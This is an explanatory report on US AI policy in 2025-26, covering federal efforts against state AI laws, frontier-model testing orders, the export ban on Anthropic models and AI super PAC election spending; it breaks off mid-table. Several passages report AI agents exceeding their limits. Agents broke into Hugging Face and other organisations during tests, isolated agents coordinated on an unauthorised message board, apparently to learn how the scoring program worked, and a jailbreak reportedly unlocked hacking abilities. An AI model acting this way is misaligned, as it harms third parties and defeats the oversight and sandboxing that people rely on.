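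The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to make in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The Court upheld the ban, even though almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states and farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would bear most of the cost. It rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it controls business elsewhere in practice, even when the law treats the state's own producers the same way. California had lost the 2012 slaughterhouse case because a federal law forbade extra state requirements. No such law covered the pens, and none covers frontier models.

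AI companies could still argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on interstate trade. Five justices in the pork case thought the farmers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, though those five disagreed on whether a court could weigh it against the moral benefit California claimed. A company might do better than the farmers did against a law with large costs and little visible benefit, but it would have a hard time against one that only requires a developer worth billions of dollars to publish a safety plan.

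Free speech may be the more promising ground for challenging such a law. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social network X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A safety plan is also compelled speech, but much of it is factual (which tests a company runs, who reviews them, what happens after a failure), and courts usually allow governments to require factual statements from businesses. Requirements that a company judge how dangerous its model is would be easier to challenge.

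Mondaq's survey of the deadlines, *March 2026* (2026), reported that the task force hadn't yet sued anyone, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify the laws first. Then xAI and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the act. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the new version clarifies that existing federal and state civil rights laws are the standard for judging bias in housing, jobs, lending and other important decisions.

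The administration can reasonably count this as a success, since the only law Trump had named was gone. It is less clear how much the lawsuit contributed. Governor Polis had doubted the act from the start, and legislators had already postponed it from February to June. The state also had a working group on the law by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). Federal pressure probably sped up a change that Colorado was already considering. Because no judge ruled, the department gained no precedent to use against another state.

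In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, a document in which the government gives a court its views without becoming a party. The dispute doesn't concern extinction risk, so the filing fits better with a general objection to state regulation of AI, or with a wish to help Musk's company, than with scepticism about catastrophic risk.

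The task force has since been absorbed into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, created in a memorandum of 13 October 2026 and the department announced on 5 November. The new group took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026). National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the memorandum's six tasks, which are mostly about prosecuting foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. None mentions state laws. The new group also coordinates the department's civil suits, so it could still sue a state, but suing states was the old group's sole responsibility and is at most a small part of the new one's.

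### Broadband money without a list

Trump told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of their money from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use for the moratorium. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money a state has left after paying to build its networks. These funds are large, at about $21 billion, because the administration changed the bidding rules in 2025 to favour cheaper technology. That is roughly forty times the $500 million fund to which the Senate's parliamentarian had limited Cruz's condition.

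The legal difficulty is that Congress created the programme, and the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold five per cent of certain highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Congress must state such conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the money, and it can't threaten to withhold so much that a state has no real choice. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress had gone too far by threatening to withhold all of states' funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

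Those limits apply to Congress, and the president has even less freedom. In his first term, Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from cities that refused to help with deportations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that he couldn't do so without permission from Congress. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made the same objection to the AI order, telling Roll Call that the government is limited in how far it can change grant conditions unilaterally. He called the plan a "hodgepodge" of faulty legal theories.

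The White House evidently foresaw some of these problems, because the condition applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the law may not allow it at all. Trump also told the department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects and the AI services that need fast connections. That explanation is meant to link the condition to the purpose of the money, but it isn't very convincing, because a telephone company can lay cable to a farm in Colorado regardless of what the state requires of software that ranks job applicants.

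The department missed its March deadline for both the list and the condition. Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, then promised guidance on the leftover money by the end of the summer. On 3 September her agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), said some of the money would go to homes and businesses still without service, and the next day it said more guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of that month, senators from both parties were asking for the guidance. One of them, Jeanne Shaheen, represents New Hampshire, which had received $18.6 million for building networks and had nearly $200 million waiting (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

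Still, the threat to withhold funds affected state lawmaking before anyone had carried it out. In April 2026, Missouri's senators were debating a bill to ensure that a person or company is always legally responsible for harm done by AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that some senators hesitated because the state could lose $900 million in leftover funds. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing the money would mean an expected loss of $90 million. The bill was also similar to the approach Vance later favored, which was to try liability law before new regulation.

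An unpublished list can discourage more states than a published one, because any legislature may fear that its bill would be included. NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, tried to limit that fear in March by saying the agency meant to target only a "handful" of laws that directly affect the development and success of AI. A frontier safety law fits that description better than most, and a broad liability law like Missouri's might too.

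### What the FCC and FTC were asked to do

Federal agencies can override state law with their own rules, but only on subjects that Congress has assigned to them. Trump told the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications, to consider a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose. A federal standard could displace conflicting laws such as SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

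AI models are not obviously a communications service. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC cannot override state laws in areas where it has no authority to regulate. The commission had just dropped most of its rules on broadband providers and wanted to stop states from writing their own, but the court rejected the blanket ban. To displace SB 53, the FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers, an odd claim for an administration that wants less regulation. If it succeeded, it would also create a federal disclosure rule for frontier models, the kind of requirement Trump ended in January 2025. The FCC's 90 days start only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the department's delay held up this step too.

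The FTC protects consumers and competition, and its founding statute forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The administration argues that this statute can override state laws against algorithmic discrimination. It reasons that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers, and that such a state law may push a company to adjust those answers so they don't disadvantage a protected group. If the company hides the adjustment, it deceives its customers. The state has then required something that federal law forbids, so the state law must yield.

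The FTC set out its position on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, in a proposed policy statement approved by 2 votes to 0. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the statement as aimed directly at Colorado's revised act. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) interprets it as suggesting that federal law may override state laws that require deceptive conduct. Moriarty found no meaningful argument in it for overriding state laws. He thinks it mainly extends the FTC's reach over AI companies, because the same reasoning about implied promises could apply to privacy, data security or hidden advertising.

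Moriarty seems to have the stronger argument on preemption. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them clearly what its model is designed to do. A company in Colorado could then adjust its hiring software to satisfy the state and disclose the adjustment to satisfy the FTC. Since it can obey both laws, they don't conflict. The first step in the argument for preemption is also doubtful, because when software gives a job applicant 71 points out of 100, there is often no true score that the company would be falsifying if it stopped counting, say, a gap in employment that mostly affects mothers.

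Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, objected in joint comments that the FTC was exceeding its powers and couldn't displace state laws that Congress had left alone. The statement would only announce how the FTC interprets its statute, and a court could disagree. It also has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A law like SB 53 doesn't require a company to change a model's answers, so it would remain in force even if courts fully accepted the theory.

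Legislation was the only tool in the order with a secure legal basis, since Congress can plainly regulate a national industry and override state laws. But it was politically difficult, and Sacks and Kratsios had to propose something Congress hadn't already rejected. The White House published their framework in March 2026.

### Letters and phone calls

The White House can ask a state legislator to drop a bill without any legal authority to block it. In February 2026 its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-page memo about a Utah bill, HB 286, calling it "unfixable" and saying the administration was "categorically opposed". Roll Call obtained the memo and noted that it contained no legal reasons.

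The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, wanted large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, assess the risks of their models and report certain safety incidents to the state. He also wanted to protect employees who raised concerns. Two months earlier, Trump had promised that a national framework would protect children and had told his advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. Fiefia had said in December that he supported a national framework, but that Congress should pass it and states should be able to protect their people until then.

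This is the clearest case of the White House opposing a catastrophic-risk law. The bill applied to large developers, so anyone who took such risks seriously but worried about burdening startups could have suggested amendments. Calling the bill "unfixable" implies that no amendment would have been enough. But the White House also used letters and calls against bills in Nebraska and Tennessee. In Louisiana, legislators told Nola.com that they had withdrawn or stopped work on four bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office told them the White House opposed the bills. Given how many bills it opposed, the White House seems to object to state AI regulation in general. A low estimate of the danger would have made it easier to extend that objection to rules for frontier models.

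White House pressure works best on the president's own party. A Republican in Louisiana may need the White House's support in a primary or its help after a hurricane. A Democrat in California may gain votes by defying it. The states where the industry has its companies and customers were the most able to regulate it and had the least reason to yield.

### The frontier-model laws that remained

Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), which announced the industry trade group's annual survey on 1 December, reached a similar conclusion about the year as a whole and stressed that interest in regulation was bipartisan.

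California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue:

- They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it.
- Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played.
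- They must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report with each new model. All frontier developers must tell the emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

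SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One listed cause is a model evading the control of its developer or user. California made companies plan for this danger, which the federal Action Plan never mentions. But the state can't stop a release or order a company to run a particular test, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it.

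Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed their own frontier-model bill, SB 315, in 2026.

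The differences between California's and New York's laws are a fair test of the complaint about fifty sets of rules. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit will usually meet California's 15-day limit as well. It still has to deal with two regulators and two definitions of an incident, but the extra legal work is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

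## Why did the White House adopt pre-release testing in 2026, and how far did it go?

While states were passing laws on frontier models, the White House began arranging its own checks on the models, mainly because they had become very good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it worried that the model could find and potentially exploit software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos and Chinese developers were racing to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

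If defenders can use such a model a few weeks before everyone else, they have time to fix the worst flaws before criminals start looking for them. People can find this argument persuasive without believing that AI might escape human control.

Mythos probably sped up work that had already begun. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described plans for the Pentagon to lead security tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. One of its two sources said the planning had begun before Mythos appeared.

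### Tests by agreement

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, under Biden. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Action Plan and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

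Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A normal version might refuse to write an attack on a power company, so testing it would show little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Officials from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to stop a release.

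The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a much stricter approach, saying that companies might release future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the comparison inside the administration (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). Sacks said on television that officials should focus on strengthening American systems, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months.

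The draft order that followed was much closer to Sacks's advice than to Hassett's. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) examined a leaked copy and found that most of it directed the government to protect its own computers. Under the draft, developers could choose to give officials up to 90 days of early access to their most capable models. The draft also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

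### The signing that Trump cancelled

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. He called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives he had invited were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

Sacks had left the White House staff two months earlier, but his part in the cancellation is the best documented. He called Trump that morning without telling the officials who had worked on the order. They had thought he supported it until the night before, when he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory, according to the Daily Tribune's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026).

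Accounts conflict about the roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied that he had killed the order. Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the president had dropped it, according to an AFP report on TRT World. If Musk did object, it wasn't to testing as such, because his company xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests sixteen days before.

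The industry was divided too. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that its opponents found allies among accelerationists in the vice president's office and at Hassett's own National Economic Council. An anonymous source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" and that Trump "just hates regulation". The first remark is odd, since the draft dealt with hacking and most people who fear extinction from AI wanted far more than a voluntary security check.

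Critics also had practical objections. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so a 90-day review could leave CAISI with a backlog. A company that took part would also release its model later than a rival that didn't. Others asked why the Treasury would lead the search for software flaws when more specialised agencies already did this work. They also asked whether a developer could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

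Sacks was right that governments sometimes turn voluntary programmes into compulsory ones. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted this but thought cancelling the order made arbitrary demands more likely, because officials would still want access to dangerous models but would have no agreed procedure for getting it. They quoted Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who called such improvised arrangements "opaque and essentially lawless".

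Not all of Trump's supporters sided with Sacks. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged the president to require testing of advanced models. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) argued that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI.

### What changed in twelve days

Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it couldn't put off a policy forever while models grew more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, approved the order that night and signed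 it the next day.

Companies had asked for 14 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the May draft and the final text.

| Provision | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's representative | Director of NIST | Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
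| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause ruling out compulsory licences under the order | Included | Included |

The unchanged rows matter because some reports credited Sacks with them. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But the leaked May draft already made the framework voluntary and included that clause. Sacks may have won both points in earlier negotiations, or defended them against a late challenge, but he didn't gain them as a condition of reviving the order.

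Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said officials had agreed to cover only models that were a big step forward in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not routine updates. That limit doesn't appear in the order, so whether it holds depends on how officials set the threshold.

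Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had "won the battle of delaying the executive order" but "lost the war". Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's opposite conclusion, that the shorter window was the industry's latest victory. Cooksey's view fits the order's text better, since the government kept nearly everything in the draft, but waiting two months less mattered a great deal to developers.

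### A secret test of hacking ability

The final text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". Biden's reporting rule and several state laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models count. Trump's order uses ability instead, and the arrangement works in four steps:

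1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how well a model must do to count as covered.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
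4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public and can use it to protect important systems.

The order's 30-day window ends when the model is released to those partners. News reports, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), usually described it as the 30 days before public release, but the public may wait longer. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and sends it to a group of banks on 31 March. If the banks need two weeks to repair their systems, the public gets the model on 14 April, more than six weeks after officials did.

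Testing a model's abilities has an advantage over measuring the computation used to train it. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one, and a hacking test could catch such a model. But the order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered, although CAISI could still examine it under its separate agreements.

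Secrecy keeps developers from training models on the test questions and avoids giving attackers a guide, but it also makes the results hard for anyone else to check. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. Görgen objects that the NSA's job is to protect the United States, so the public may never learn what the testers found. He reports that CAISI removed the details of its May agreements from its website within days, and that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were competing for control of the testing.

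The NSA may also want early access for its own purposes, since flaws that no one else knows about are useful for spying. Its testing could help protect American banks as well as aid US espionage, but these aims conflict when the agency has to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, was glad that Trump had avoided compulsory licences, but warned against using the programme to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, supported the NSA's role and shared Jain's worry. Although developers take part by choice, officials help choose the trusted partners and can favour one bank or security firm over another.

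Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) puts the agencies' deadline for finishing the tests and the framework at 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official did not describe its contents.

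### The export ban of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out licences under his new framework, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even an employee at its American offices. The letter arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for everyone.

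The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon claimed in a report to have found one that unlocked Fable's hacking abilities, according to CyberScoop. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly and damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

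Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the department place temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department used these powers in two new ways:

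- It apparently treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Biden's diffusion rule had covered only a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training.
- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote use of software wasn't an export unless they also transferred technology or source code.

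Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. The directive's worldwide scope was also hard to justify under a regulation aimed at particular countries. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

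On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that customers regained access on 1 July. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick acted after Anthropic accepted conditions that included proactively looking for and addressing security problems. GovCon Wire lists pre-release access and evaluation among Anthropic's commitments to the government.

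The directive looks very much like the approval system that Sacks opposes, but without a public standard or a fixed deadline. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and the model returned only after the government agreed. The June order didn't prevent this. Its clause against licensing covers only its own section on frontier models, and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers, so officials could still use other laws.

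Officials appear to have been worried about powerful hacking models in general, and not only about Anthropic. On 26 June another developer announced that it was limiting a new release to trusted partners at the government's request, though it had not received a public ban. The administration may still have been punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" in March and effectively blacklisted.

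Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that, without a settled procedure, a frightened White House would overreach. By 12 June Trump had signed an order to create one, but agencies still had seven weeks to write the procedure. The June dispute is a fair example of what they feared, though it doesn't show whether the finished procedure would have prevented the ban.

### The break-ins and the September accord

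By late summer, AI companies had to explain break-ins by their own agents. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents' abilities, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

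No criminal or foreign government had ordered these cyberattacks. On 12 September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Sacks replied that companies did not need permission to slow down, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

Trump nevertheless announced a new executive order and an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

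An independent auditor could be a real improvement. The staff who build a model have reasons to want it released on time, and an outsider with access to the company's records might notice a problem the staff had played down. The auditor can report it to a board committee, which can overrule the managers. How well this works depends on who chooses the auditor, what records the auditor sees and whether anyone outside the company learns the result.

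The accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and the Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it could conceivably face a case for deceiving its customers, but the government couldn't use the accord to stop a release.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers, since it can demand documents and sue companies that deceive the public. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it.

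In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, Kupor and Michael, who link it to the intelligence agencies, the civil service and the Pentagon. It is separate from the Justice Department's task force of almost the same name. The force has 120 days to complete an assessment, which puts the deadline in early 2027.

### A reversal on hacking but not on loss of control

Trump's June order changed the administration's direction on cyberattacks. Sixteen months after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump was asking companies to let intelligence agencies test their models. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a more cautious approach. But Warner called the order a rehash of Biden's 2023 order and other earlier proposals, and said the administration had belatedly discovered a need to redo what it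 had dismantled.

Trump's testing policy only partly resembles Biden's. Biden legally required developers to report the results of whatever safety tests they ran. Trump asks them to let the government run its own tests, which can find problems that a developer missed or preferred not to look for, but companies can refuse.

The White House denied that it had changed its mind. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance American innovation, and Trump opens the order by boasting of the constraints he had removed. The denial had some basis, since the Action Plan had already recommended testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks, and CAISI had never stopped testing. Mythos made a danger that the administration already accepted look much more urgent.

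The June order changed almost nothing on loss of control. It didn't restore the duty to report tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible could support every part of the order, and a 30-day head start for defenders fits Sacks's view that Mythos poses a catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

The attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a failure of control, and a test of hacking ability measures only part of that danger. Two models could get the same score even if one breaks into computers only when a tester asks and the other does so without permission because it would help with an unrelated task. The second model is far harder to use safely. To tell them apart, testers have to watch what the models do when they have a chance to break the rules and see no sign that anyone is checking.

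The government's testing centre went partly in this direction with its October advice on agents, but that advice is also voluntary. The June order does not require developers to tell the NSA that a model has attacked somebody without instructions, although California's SB 53 requires them to report some serious incidents to the state.

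## What did the industry's election spending achieve?

While Trump's officials were working out how to test frontier models, investors and AI companies spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, counted $79 million from AI-focused super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats (White 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not donate to them or coordinate its advertising with their campaigns.

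Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won. But it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats and lost its biggest competitive race. Public First wanted stricter rules. A smaller share of its candidates won, though the winners include candidates who wrote two prominent state AI laws.

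### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It supports a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Andreessen, one of the network's largest donors, became an official adviser to Trump when he joined Trump's science council in March 2026.

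The network claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for that year showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April it was claiming $140 million, which apparently included pledges. Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

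Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. In October it added Building the Future, which ran advertisements supporting data centres. The network moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group says this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

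Some of the advertisements barely touched on AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that it didn't mention AI explicitly and said only that he supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but voters learned nothing from the advertisement about preemption or safety testing. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, was more open about AI in Kansas, where it backed Senator Roger Marshall, who lost. The group praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate the technology for their own benefit.

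Meta set up its own committees and focused on state races. By June 2026, those committees had spent $1.9 million, mainly in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. Two more Meta committees, with $65 million between them, had not yet spent anything, so the company's final total may be much higher.

### Public First and Anthropic

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Like its rival, it has an arm for each party. It also has a nonprofit, Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $20 million by early March 2026. The nonprofit later reported raising $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

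Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because a nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on lobbying and issue campaigns and use more of its other donors' money for elections. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the network.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Together, these figures exceed White's total of $79 million, perhaps because hers covers only direct spending on congressional races. Either way, the side that wanted more regulation had at least as much money, and much of it also came from the technology industry.

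Smaller groups joined in. Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists, was founded in June to oppose the industry's super PACs. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which focused mainly on AI regulation.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. He was running for Congress in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan, so the June primary would in effect decide the seat. Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against him, about 15 per cent of what the network says it spent on the midterms. Public First spent about $15 million backing him. In total, AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

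Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted safety rules. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but it isn't clear that the network caused his defeat, since his supporters outspent it by more than two to one. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that the network never celebrated the defeat, and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible.

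Leading the Future says it objects to a patchwork of state laws, but as a congressman Bores could only have helped write federal ones. The network may have opposed him because it expected him to push for strict federal rules or vote against preemption. It may also have wanted to show other state legislators that sponsoring a bill like his could make them targets. Its donors could have had any of these motives without thinking extinction was impossible, but people who took the danger seriously would probably have picked a different first target than the sponsor of a safety law.

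### The other races

AI groups had a clear stake in several other contests. The figures below come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

| Race | Candidate | Main AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for | Lost |
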